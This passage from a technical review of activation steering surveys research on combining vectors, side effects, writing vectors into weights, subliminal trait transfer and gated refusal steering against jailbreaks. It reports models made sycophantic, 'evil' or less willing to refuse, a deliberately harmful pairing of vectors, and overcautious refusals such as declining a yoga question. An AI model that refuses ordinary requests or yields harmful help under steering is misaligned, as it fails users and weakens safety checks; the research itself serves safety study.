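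The results got worse with more vectors. Subbiah and colleagues asked the models to write emails and summaries for users with several preferences, and a judge scored how well the text matched those preferences, from −2 to 2. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or less. Some of the vectors were weaker on these tasks even on their own. For example, the vectors for second-person narration and for a structure with headers carried over poorly from the short questions the researchers had used to make them.

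Part of the decline occurs because the unit norm method averages the vectors and keeps the shared coefficient fixed, so each of four vectors gets a quarter of the coefficient, compared with half when there are two. If the vectors are perpendicular, the combined vector is also about 30% shorter with four than with two, which would explain why coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added vectors. They suggest raising the coefficient with the number of traits, which adds another setting to tune.

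Differences in starting strength may explain much of the difference from *PERSONA*. Subbiah and colleagues had already turned each vector up about as far as they could while keeping the text coherent, so adding a second at full strength was likely to make it incoherent. They searched coefficients from about 1 to 5, while *PERSONA*'s addition test used 1. Writing styles also conflict, since a sentence can't easily be formal, rhyming and full of emojis at once. Honesty and refusal rarely show in ordinary answers, so they may combine better than four styles, but none of these three studies tried combining them.

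### When a sum has an unrelated meaning

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) challenges the idea that vectors have fixed meanings that can be added together. He found counterexamples in common language models to two assumptions from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic: that a model represents a combination of features by adding their vectors, and that it represents a stronger feature by a longer vector.

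In his first experiment, he trained a single direction that steers towards only one of four tasks at a time, depending on the coefficient. One of these tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In the second, he trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

A small formula shows how a network could respond like this. If $x$ is the strength of the push, then

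$$\max(0,\,x-1)-2\max(0,\,x-2)+\max(0,\,x-3)$$

is 0 up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is back to 0 from 3 onwards. A few such responses, centred on different strengths, would give one direction a different effect at each.

Hewitt found his vectors by optimisation, with a loss that rewards the desired answers and penalises other changes in the model's output. The obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural, whereas a difference of means comes from activations the model produced. Hewitt sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural, because an average of points in a space with thousands of dimensions is an odd object too. He also argues that optimised vectors steer better and damage the text less. He invites anyone who cares about the distinction to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

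Hewitt's reply answers the objection based on the word "natural", but it doesn't answer a simpler one. He was searching for vectors with these strange properties, and a search through thousands of dimensions can find exceptions that a developer would rarely encounter when building a vector from averages of honest and dishonest answers. His experiments prove that such collisions exist, but not how common they are. In *PERSONA*, adding vectors together gave almost exactly the predicted results. Subbiah and colleagues' combinations often failed, but their judges scored only the intended preferences and coherence, so the scores would not have shown an unrelated third behaviour. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to relying on this without checking.

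Rare exceptions can matter a great deal for safety. Someone could deliberately build two vectors that pass every test separately but do something harmful together. A developer who optimises a vector at one strength also has little reason to expect the same behaviour at another. The safest course is to test the exact combination of vectors, layers and coefficients the model will use, and to test again after any change. Testing every combination in advance isn't feasible. Calcagni's twelve traits alone allow 66 pairs and 4,083 combinations of two or more, even at fixed strengths.

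### Changes nobody intended

A single vector can change behaviour that has no obvious link to its purpose. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 Alignment Forum post, argued that steering often makes models significantly less capable and that many researchers either don't measure this loss or use methods that understate it.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark for such side effects. It has 18 datasets covering nine areas, including bias, hallucination, social behaviour, moral and political judgment, and reasoning. The researchers steered three small models for one purpose at a time, using five methods, and measured what happened everywhere else. If $y_d$ is the score on an unrelated dataset before steering and $y_d'$ the score afterwards, the side effect over $n$ datasets is

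$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d'-y_d\big)^2}$$

If one of four scores moves by 20 points and the others stay the same, the root-mean-square change is 10 points. Squaring gives large changes more weight and treats improvements and declines alike, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean harm.

Moral or political judgment and social behaviour, such as flattering the user, favouring certain brands and dragging out conversations, changed most. The side effects in these areas exceeded 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B and were around 5 points in the Gemma and Qwen models. Their direction was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. In Qwen, reducing one form of demographic bias could make another worse.

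Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points, but Siu and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions, which can miss damage to a model's writing.

Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition might explain these side effects. A space with 1,600 dimensions has room for at most 1,600 exactly perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more concepts than that has to let some of them overlap. Pushing along one direction would then also push a little along others. The researchers didn't trace any particular side effect to an overlap.

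Two precautions reduced the side effects. The first was to reject any combination of layer and coefficient that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The second was gated steering, in which the software applies the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble those of prompts that need it. For most purposes, gating kept the intended effect about as strong as unfiltered steering did, with smaller side effects. Gating worked badly for bias because the test prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that the software applied the vector when it shouldn't have.

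Steering a model for another trait can accidentally change its refusals. In one *SteeringSafety* test, steering against a form of hallucination made Llama more willing to answer harmful requests, even with gating. *PERSONA* found that some personality vectors slightly weakened refusals and others slightly strengthened them, so a developer who adds a vector for tone or character needs to retest refusals with it switched on. *SteeringSafety* didn't test how much a refusal vector disturbs other behaviour, because earlier work had found that steering towards refusal makes models refuse everything.

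## Writing a steered trait into the weights

A developer who doesn't want to keep applying a control vector can try to store it in the model's weights, so that the steered model runs on ordinary software. A plain vector is easy to store because many networks already add a fixed list of numbers to their activations.

### A control vector as a bias

The last step of a layer multiplies an intermediate list of numbers $z$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds the result to the running list. In many networks the step also adds a fixed list $b$, called a bias, which is part of the weights. If the software then steers with the vector $v$ at coefficient $\alpha$, the layer's contribution is

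$$(Wz+b)+\alpha v = Wz+(b+\alpha v)$$

A developer can therefore replace $b$ with $b+\alpha v$ in the model file, stop steering, and get the same output. This works for any input, as long as the vector and coefficient are the same for every token. A bias also acts on the prompt, so it can't reproduce the effect of a vector that the software adds only to generated tokens.

Some recent models have no bias terms. Their developers could add one, but then standard software may not load the file. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, came across another way while repairing Qwen3.5-0.8B. When this model reasons before answering, it tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished its reasoning on only one or two of 500 maths problems and scored 15.4%. Syed fine-tuned only the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients, using the model's own correct answers,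 and accuracy rose to between 41% and 45%.

Just four columns of the matrices in the first three layers contained 888 of those weights. A matrix multiplies each number in its input by one column of weights, and these four columns belonged to numbers that hardly varied from token to token. One of these numbers averaged −2.688, with a standard deviation of 0.067. When a number is constant, changing its column adds the same vector to the output at every token. For example, if the number is always 2, adding (0.1, 0) to its column adds (0.2, 0) to the output.

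To check this, Syed trained only the four columns, calculated the three vectors (one per layer) that should be equivalent to the change, and added them to the unedited model at run time. On 96 problems, the model with the vectors scored 45.8%, the edited model 42.7% and the original 11.5%. The first two still behaved somewhat differently, since the edited model finished 69 answers and the model with the vectors finished 57. Storing all three vectors in the first layer mostly failed, scoring about 21%, so a stored vector has to stay at the layer it was meant for.

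Once the vector is stored in the weights, an exact duplicate of the model includes it, so even on Lewis's view the model itself now has the disposition. But the calculation is the same as when the vector was added at run time, so the vector keeps all its faults, including any tendency to push some inputs the wrong way.

### Why a gate needs more than a constant

The selective methods that Herbster and colleagues prefer don't reduce to a bias, because the size of the push depends on the token. Mirroring, for example, pushes a token by $2\alpha\,\max(0,\,m-\hat v\cdot h)$ along the steering direction. This is the form of a single artificial neuron that adds the vector in proportion to how far the token falls short of the boundary $m$. A developer could in principle add such a neuron to the model, but only approximately, because neurons in current models take rescaled activations as input and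 often have smooth thresholds. Sending tokens to a fixed target is harder to imitate, since a token just short of the boundary moves a long way while one just past it doesn't move at all. A gate set once per prompt is harder still, because its setting has to reach every later token.

Between a constant and a gate there is a simpler option. Suppose a developer adds to $W$ a matrix made from two vectors, $u$ and $r$:

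$$(W+u\,r^\top)z = Wz+(r\cdot z)\,u$$

This is called a rank-one edit. It always pushes along $u$, and $r$ determines how strongly for each input. There is no threshold, but a well-chosen $r$ can make the push large on tokens where it is needed and small on most others.

### The GPT-6 Astra edit

A much-discussed edit from November 2026 turned out to work this way. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without any gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the same 500 problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, this time with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The researchers took this as evidence that leading models can "natively" read and write weights. In this experiment, though, Astra had more to work from than the raw numbers. It wrote Python programs and could run the small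 model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, as Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, goes through the edit step by step. Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a repetitive version of each. The difference of means between the two kinds gave a direction $u$ along which the activations move when the model loops. Astra then picked 64 columns in each of two middle layers and changed each column $w$ to

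$$w' = w-6\,(u\cdot w)\,u$$

A column that used to add 1 unit along $u$ now adds −5, so neurons that pushed the model towards looping now push it away, more strongly the more active they are. In an early test on practice problems, removing the loop direction from every column in those layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction raised it to only 12.5%.

Astra deserves credit for working out the procedure, but Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, conclude that the edit is a special case of context-dependent steering, with a fixed direction made from data and a strength that is linear in the current activations. They also improved it by training the "sensing vector" ($r$ in the formula above). Barry did something similar by solving for an $r$ that pushes looping tokens by at least a set amount and barely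 pushes productive ones. The result matched Astra's accuracy while changing an eighth as many weights.

Syed's comparison shows how much an edit might gain by depending on context. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's largely constant edit scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%. With the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's 45.7%. The constant push makes the model stop early whether or not it has the answer, and only 52.2% of the finished answers with Syed's edit were right, compared with 76.8% with Astra's. The two edits also use different layers and directions, so the dependence on context may not fully explain the difference. Adding a larger version of Syed's edit to Astra's raised the score to 62.2% at half strength but lowered it to 49.7% at full strength. Stored vectors evidently need their coefficients tuned together, as vectors applied at run time do.

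Looping is a fault rather than a character trait, and Astra brought little improvement to a small Gemma model that rarely loops. The edit let the model use an ability it already had, which fits Bas and Novak's view that vectors change dispositions but don't add knowledge.

### Task vectors made from control vectors

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Adding it to the original weights gives the fine-tuned behaviour, and subtracting it can suppress that behaviour. Getting one normally requires fine-tuning, but Perin and colleagues compute a substitute from a control vector.

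Their method needs the control vector scaled to length 1, $\hat v$, the average input $\bar z$ of the matrix they want to edit, and the matrix itself. They first split $W$ into its principal input directions $q_i$, each with a number $\sigma_i$ for how strongly the matrix responds to it (the singular value decomposition). The edit is

$$\Delta W = \hat v\,r^\top, \qquad r = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\bar z\cdot q_i)\,\sigma_i\,q_i$$

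This is another rank-one edit. The signs guarantee that the edit pushes the average input in the intended direction, and the $\sigma_i$ make it as large as the original matrix, so one coefficient works for layers of different sizes.

The guarantee holds only for the average input. For example, if a matrix doubles the first component of its input and leaves the second unchanged, and the average input is (1, −1), then $r$ is (2, −1). The average input gets a push of 3, but an input of (0, 1) gets a push of −1, which is in the wrong direction. How often this happens in a real model is an empirical question.

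Perin and colleagues applied the edit to the matrices that produce the output of attention, and compared it with run-time steering in the style of *Persona vectors*. For each method, they considered only settings that kept coherence at 70 out of 100 or more, and chose the one with the highest trait score.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering at run time | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 0.0 | 14.1 | 63.3 |
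| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 17.0 | 61.5 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 3.6 | 63.9 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, evil | 0.0 | 8.6 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 11.5 | 89.0 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 4.4 | 90.5 | 89.8 |

The edit also suppressed traits better than steering did. In a test where Llama started with an evil score of 95.4, steering lowered the score to 58.7 and the edit lowered it to 0.5. When the researchers amplified the traits, Llama's accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 0.15 points, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by up to 3.7 points.

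The edit's advantage must come from what it does, such as acting on the output of attention and varying with the input, rather than from being stored in the weights. Software could get exactly the same effect by computing $r\cdot z$ at run time and adding that much of $\hat v$. Izawa and colleagues also got better results by steering part of attention than by steering the running list.

Developers who can do some training have a stronger but riskier option. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. The resulting direction often generalised further than activation steering before it damaged the model's general abilities. In Perin and colleagues' comparison, it raised Llama's evil score to 90.7, much higher than their own method did.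 But when they used it to suppress hallucination, Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.1% to 0.3%.

### Rewarding the model for its own steered answers

*VSPO* uses steering only during training. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to a question and training makes the better ones more likely. An ordinary version runs into trouble if the model almost never shows the wanted behaviour, because then there is nothing to reward. *VSPO* gets round this by steering the attempts at different strengths, for example with coefficients of −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each attempt earns

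$$\text{reward} = \text{task reward}+k\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the coefficient used for that attempt and $k$ sets how much the behaviour counts.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $k$ is 1. If the attempts at −0.3, 0 and 0.15 are correct and the other two are wrong, the rewards in order of coefficient are 0.7, −0.15, 1, 1.15 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6. Training makes the three correct attempts more likely, especially the one at 0.15, and the two wrong ones less likely. The attempt with the highest coefficient falls below the average because its answer is wrong. The update applies to the model without the vector, so the model gradually learns to write unaided what it wrote under steering.

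*VSPO* tests this on four behaviours: how expert an explanation sounds, how confidently the model expresses itself, how long its answers are, and whether it resists misleading context. On maths and general knowledge questions, the method controlled these behaviours better than adding a conventional reward for them or fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, and it kept or improved accuracy. These results compare it only with other kinds of training, so they don't show whether the trained model has more of the trait than a steered one.

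The behaviour part of the formula's reward is the coefficient itself, with no check on whether the answer shows the behaviour. This is a weakness for traits because Braun and colleagues found many inputs that steering pushes the wrong way. On those inputs, *VSPO* would reward the model for the opposite of what the developer wants. The proof that the method learns faster therefore assumes a vector that favours the target behaviour.

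### Learning from a steered teacher

A model can acquire a trait by training on the outputs of a steered model, a possibility Calcagni's essay left open. In some cases, this works even when the outputs don't show the trait.

The evidence comes from research on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered. They prompted a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student copy of the model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, much as a control vector would. That shift affects everything the teacher writes, including the numbers, and the student can predict the numbers better by learning the same shift. The learned shift then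 also affects what the student says about animals.

In their main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned students on 10,000 number sequences. They removed any that alluded to the trait, using another model to flag such things as a 9 that might refer to a cat's nine lives. With a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher, students named the cat as their favourite animal 67.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. Three further experiments tested the explanation:

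- When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations but left the prompt in place, the effect almost disappeared.
- When they dropped the prompt and steered the teacher with the vector, students still acquired the preference.
- When they reset the student's activations along the direction it had learned to those of the original model, more than half of the trait went away.

They then used teachers steered with ordinary control vectors, including ones for happiness, conciseness and talking like a pirate. The students always learned the vector, even when it was random, but their behaviour changed only if the vector also worked at run time. Vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang, which had little effect on the teacher, had little effect on the student. Among 16 animals, how well run-time steering worked correlated at 0.75 with how well the preference passed to the student,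 and preferences for the four animals that steering couldn't promote at all didn't transfer. Distillation therefore seems to store traits that steering can already produce, but it doesn't seem to make a weak vector effective.

The process is also fragile. It worked best when the researchers trained only a LoRA. When they trained all the weights, students learned steering vectors less consistently, and the animal preferences didn't transfer. The preferences also didn't transfer between different models. Qwen students of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters didn't pick up a preference for cats from the 7-billion-parameter teacher's numbers. The trace in the data is also faint. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats learning from it as recovering a signal from noisy measurements, and finds that correcting for the uneven noise brings the learned direction much closer to the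 teacher's.

A developer who wants to pass on a trait can train the student on ordinary answers that show it. This should be easier than training on numbers, and should work across different models, because the student can also learn from the content. The number experiments matter more as a warning that a model trained on text from a steered copy of itself may pick up everything else in the vector, including the carelessness that came with *PERSONA*'s nervous vector. Filtering the text won't reliably prevent this.

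These results also support Beckmann and Butlin's point that fine-tuning can amount to adding a vector. Much of what Blank and colleagues' student models learned was a single direction, and Syed's fine-tuning produced a nearly constant vector without being designed to.

### What further training might do

A trait stored in a model's weights lasts through copying, restarts and new conversations. It is not yet known whether it would survive ordinary fine-tuning. Perin and colleagues call their edits persistent, but they mean that the edits need no intervention at run time. The main experiments on all these methods measure the model right after the edit or training, without training it further on something else.

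Blank and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning a model on text from its unedited version could undo a stored trait. Suppose a developer stores an honesty vector in a model as a bias, then fine-tunes the model on recipes written by the original to improve its cooking advice. The two models differ only by the stored vector. If a student model learns whatever separates it from its teacher, the edited model should learn to cancel the vector, even though the recipes have nothing to do with honesty. Freezing the stored bias might not prevent this, because the other weights could learn to counteract it. Recipes written by people wouldn't carry this signal, though training on them could still weaken the trait in other ways.

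A small experiment could test how well each version of the trait survives further training. Researchers could store the trait as a bias in one copy of a model and distill it into another, then fine-tune both on unrelated text from the original model and from people, measuring the trait during training. A third copy, fine-tuned the same way but steered at run time with the original vector, would show how much of any loss comes from the stored trait fading and how much from the vector no longer fitting the model.

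Until someone does this, it is sensible to keep the vector after writing the trait into the weights. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector still worked after the model had been fine-tuned, and *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that adding a behaviour's direction back to the weights can partly undo the drift that fine-tuning causes. A developer could measure the trait after each update and use the vector to restore any loss.

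## Making a model refuse unsafe requests with a gated vector

Unlike honesty, which is welcome in every answer, refusal is useful only when a request is dangerous. A developer who wants to make a model refuse therefore needs a vector that induces refusal and a way to determine when to apply it. By 2024, researchers had largely solved the first problem for ordinary chat models, but they still have difficulty with the second.

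### Why a refusal vector can't stay on

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the few tokens that separate the instruction from the model's reply. They then subtracted the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones, for each of those tokens at each layer, which gave them many candidate vectors. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on separate prompts while changing little else.

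Adding this vector to every token at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions too. Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous and nobody should attempt the poses without proper guidance.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding a refusal direction generally makes models decline prompts they would otherwise accept, and that refusals increase most in Llama models. The effect also depends on the kind of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that one direction is enough to steer refusals that come from safety training, and that several different directions work about equally well. Even five directions together did not reliably steer refusals in general contexts.

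A vector that makes a model refuse even harmless requests, such as questions about yoga, is not useful if it is always on, so it needs a gate that turns it on only for requests that look harmful.

### Conditional activation steering

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAST, a gated method that later researchers often use as a point of comparison. CAST needs two vectors. The behaviour vector is an ordinary refusal vector. The condition vector represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and CAST uses it only for measurement, never adding it to the model's activations.

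1. **Behaviour vector.** The researchers attached 100 pairs of openings, one refusing ("Sorry I can't") and one complying ("Sure! Let me"), to 100 harmless instructions. This gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over each opening and took the first principal component as the vector $v$.
2. **Condition vector.** They had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and matched each with a harmless instruction. This time they averaged over the whole prompt, which gave the vector $c$.
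3. **Similarity test.** When a new prompt arrives, the software measures how closely its activations $h$ at one layer lie along $c$.
4. **Threshold.** It compares the result with a fixed number, $\theta$.
5. **Rule.** If the prompt passes the test, the software adds $\alpha v$ at the chosen layers for every token of the reply. Otherwise it does nothing.

The similarity is the cosine between $h$ and its projection onto $c$. Leaving aside a small nonlinear adjustment, this works out as

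$$s=\frac{|h\cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|}$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $c$ is (1, 0), then $s$ is 0.6, and a gate set to open above 0.5 would open. The formula ignores whether $h$ points with or against $c$, so nobody can tell in advance whether harmful prompts will score high or low. A search therefore tries many layers and thresholds, with the gate opening either above or below each threshold, and keeps the combination that best separates the training prompts. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opens when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. Useful thresholds for Hermes lay between 0 and 0.1, but for Zephyr, another small model, they lay between 0.4 and 0.6, so a developer has to repeat the search for every model.

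Developers can also combine conditions, so that a model refuses if a prompt contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. They can reverse a condition too, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues tested the main version on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless ones.

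| Model | No steering | Vector always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |

The gate removed almost all of the false refusals in these models and kept most of the correct ones. But these are small models from 2024 or earlier. The test was also easy, because the harmful test prompts belonged to the same 45 categories as the training prompts, and the harmless ones came from the same collection of instructions.

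### When harmful requests are rare

Most people who use a language model don't ask for anything dangerous, so a model that refuses 2.2% of harmless prompts can turn away many legitimate requests. If the gated Qwen model received a million requests, of which 1,000 were harmful, it would refuse about 22,000 harmless ones at that rate.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | 907 | 93 |
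| 999,000 harmless requests | 21,978 | 977,022 |

Only 907 of the 22,885 refusals are correct, or about 4%. If $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the model refuses, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses, the share of refusals that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

If one request in 100 were harmful instead of one in 1,000, about 29% of refusals would be correct. At one in 1,000, the false refusal rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of refusals to be correct. A test with 500 harmless prompts, where a 2.2% rate is only 11 false refusals, is too small to confirm a rate that low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no refusals.

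Without steering, the same model would have refused 458 of the harmful requests and few or none of the harmless ones. The gate therefore prevents 449 more harmful answers, and refuses about 49 harmless requests for each one it prevents. That trade-off may be worthwhile if the harmful answers could help someone build a weapon, but not if they are merely rude. An operator could also use the gate to trigger a slower, more accurate check instead of a refusal. Only the 22,885 flagged requests would need this check, though the 93 harmful ones that the gate missed would still get through.

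### AlphaSteer: a push that shrinks to nothing on harmless prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, found a more basic problem with CAST's gate. Three newer models scored 0% on two sets of maths problems when the gate was used. The researchers think the gate misclassified the problems as malicious and triggered refusals. Maths problems don't look much like the instructions the developers used as harmless examples when they set the gate.

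AlphaSteer has no threshold. It learns a matrix $\Delta$ that turns a prompt's activations directly into a push:

$$h' = h+\lambda\,\Delta h$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. The aim is for $\Delta h$ to be close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector $r$ for malicious ones. To get there, Sheng and colleagues first collect activations from many benign prompts and find the directions in which those activations have almost no extent. These directions make up what mathematicians call the null space. A matrix $P$ keeps only the part of $h$ that lies in the null space, so it reduces a benign prompt to almost nothing. The researchers then use linear regression to find the matrix that best turns what is left of each malicious prompt into $r$, with a penalty on large entries to prevent overfitting.

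Since every malicious prompt has the same target, the solution has a simple form:

$$\Delta h = (w\cdot h)\,r$$

Here $w$ is a vector orthogonal to the benign activations. AlphaSteer therefore always steers along the refusal vector, and $w$ determines how strongly, much as in the rank-one edits that store a steering vector in the weights.

A model with two activations per prompt shows both the appeal and the risk of this approach. Suppose the second activation is 0 for all the benign training prompts and about 2 for the malicious ones. The regression then gives a $w$ of about (0, 0.5).

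| Prompt | Activations | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless request | (5, 0) | None |
| Typical malicious request | (4, 2) | All of $r$ |
| Malicious request in disguise | (5, 0.5) | A quarter of $r$ |
| Harmless request of an unfamiliar kind | (3, 2) | All of $r$ |

The guarantee covers only the kinds of benign prompts that the developers collected. Even for those prompts, it is approximate in a real model, because benign activations have at least a small component in every direction and the method treats the smallest components as zero.

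Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on 100 harmful questions, each disguised in turn by seven kinds of jailbreak. They also measured usefulness as the average of four scores: two for maths, one for the quality of ordinary answers, and one for willingness to answer safe questions that sound dangerous. Each cell gives the average share of jailbreaks resisted, then the usefulness score out of 100.

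| Model | No steering | Vector always on | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% / 67 | 100% / 29 | 81% / 30 | 92% / 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% / 78 | 100% / 20 | 67% / 30 | 97% / 76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% / 64 | 99% / 2 | 73% / 25 | 98% / 62 |

With the vector always on, the models refused nearly every unsafe request but were nearly useless. AlphaSteer protected them almost as well and reduced their usefulness by at most two points. Sheng and colleagues did not test AlphaSteer on larger models or on models that reason before answering.

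### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

In *PatchBench*, another group (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaSteer with harder prompts and got worse results. For each of eight models, they collected 50 requests that the model had answered with usable harmful advice. They treated each one as a fault to repair and checked how the repair affected similar requests. A language model wrote 19 harmful variants of each request, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless neighbours, five with the same form as the original and five that reused its dangerous words in an innocent question.

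They compared four methods on four of the models. One of them, AdaSteer, adjusts steering strength according to how harmful the prompt appears from the model's activations. Each cell shows the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of similar harmless requests refused.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1% / 1.4% | 32.2% / 0.8% | 31.2% / 2.9% | 18.2% / 1.2% |
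| Vector always on | 95.6% / 33.2% | 89.9% / 36.8% | 88.4% / 52.2% | 87.1% / 71.6% |
| CAST | 82.5% / 17.6% | 67.5% / 8.6% | 81.5% / 29.2% | 58.5% / 23.2% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% / 15.6% | 77.2% / 4.0% | 88.5% / 34.7% | 87.6% / 13.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% / 5.8% | 73.2% / 4.2% | 87.7% / 26.2% | 65.8% / 5.2% |

No method was best everywhere. AlphaSteer did very well on Qwen, but on Llama it refused more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours, and on Gemma it failed to refuse about a third of the harmful requests. The neighbours it wrongly refused on Llama mostly had the same form as a harmful request, and few shared only the dangerous words. The method had apparently learned something about the form of harmful requests rather than what they ask for.

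These neighbours were meant to be difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, and using them in the base-rate formula would overstate the number of false refusals. The rates matter most to people whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about malware.

A general test of knowledge can miss this kind of damage. CAST lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU by only 0.07 points but raised its refusals of harmless neighbours from 2.9% to 29.2%. With AlphaSteer, Mistral and Gemma refused few harmless neighbours but each lost about 10 points on MMLU. Sheng and colleagues found only a small loss of usefulness with AlphaSteer, although they used other measures and didn't test these two models. Canesse and colleagues note that all the methods are sensitive to their settings, so a developer applying one to a new model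 should probably expect similarly uneven results.

### ALTSTEER: refusing and then offering something else

Making refusals less abrupt helps when some of them are mistaken. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) steers a model to refuse at the start of its reply and then explain the danger or suggest a safe alternative.

Their gate doesn't try to recognise harm. They first sort harmful prompts by whether the model refuses them on its own, and take the difference of means as a refusal vector for each layer. Both groups are harmful, so the vector should mostly reflect refusal. For a new prompt, the software calculates the cosine similarity between the last token's activations and the refusal vector at every layer, then averages the results:

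$$s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos(h_l,v_l)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The gate opens if $s$ is above zero, which means that the model already leans towards refusing. No search for a threshold is needed.

A second vector comes from the contrast between refusals with an explanation and bare refusals to the same prompts. Kwon and colleagues remove whatever part of it lies along the refusal vector. During the reply, they phase the refusal vector out and strengthen the other one. At token $i$ out of a maximum of $T$, the two coefficients are

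$$\alpha_{\text{refuse}}\left(1-\sqrt{i/T}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_{\text{alternative}}\left(1+\sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

On Llama 3.1 8B the starting values are 1.5 and 1.0, and $T$ is 512. By token 128 they have become 0.75 and 1.5.

ALTSTEER changed how Llama refused much more than how often it refused. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 93.5% to 92.3%, but the share of replies that both refused and offered an alternative rose from 12.9% to 79.0%. Llama's maths scores and its willingness to answer safe questions that sound alarming barely changed. But with CAST, its score on school maths problems fell from 74.6% to 0.4%, which confirms Sheng and colleagues' finding. Qwen2.5 7B had less to gain from ALTSTEER because it already offered alternatives most of the time.

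With steering, 18.0% of the alternatives Llama offered across four sets of harmful requests contained information that could assist the harmful goal, up from 8.6% without steering. Llama also offered alternatives three times as often, so the share of all its replies that included such information rose from about 2% to about 13%. The share with a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. For ordinary advice, the extra help may be worth the risk, but for questions about weapons a bare refusal seems safer.

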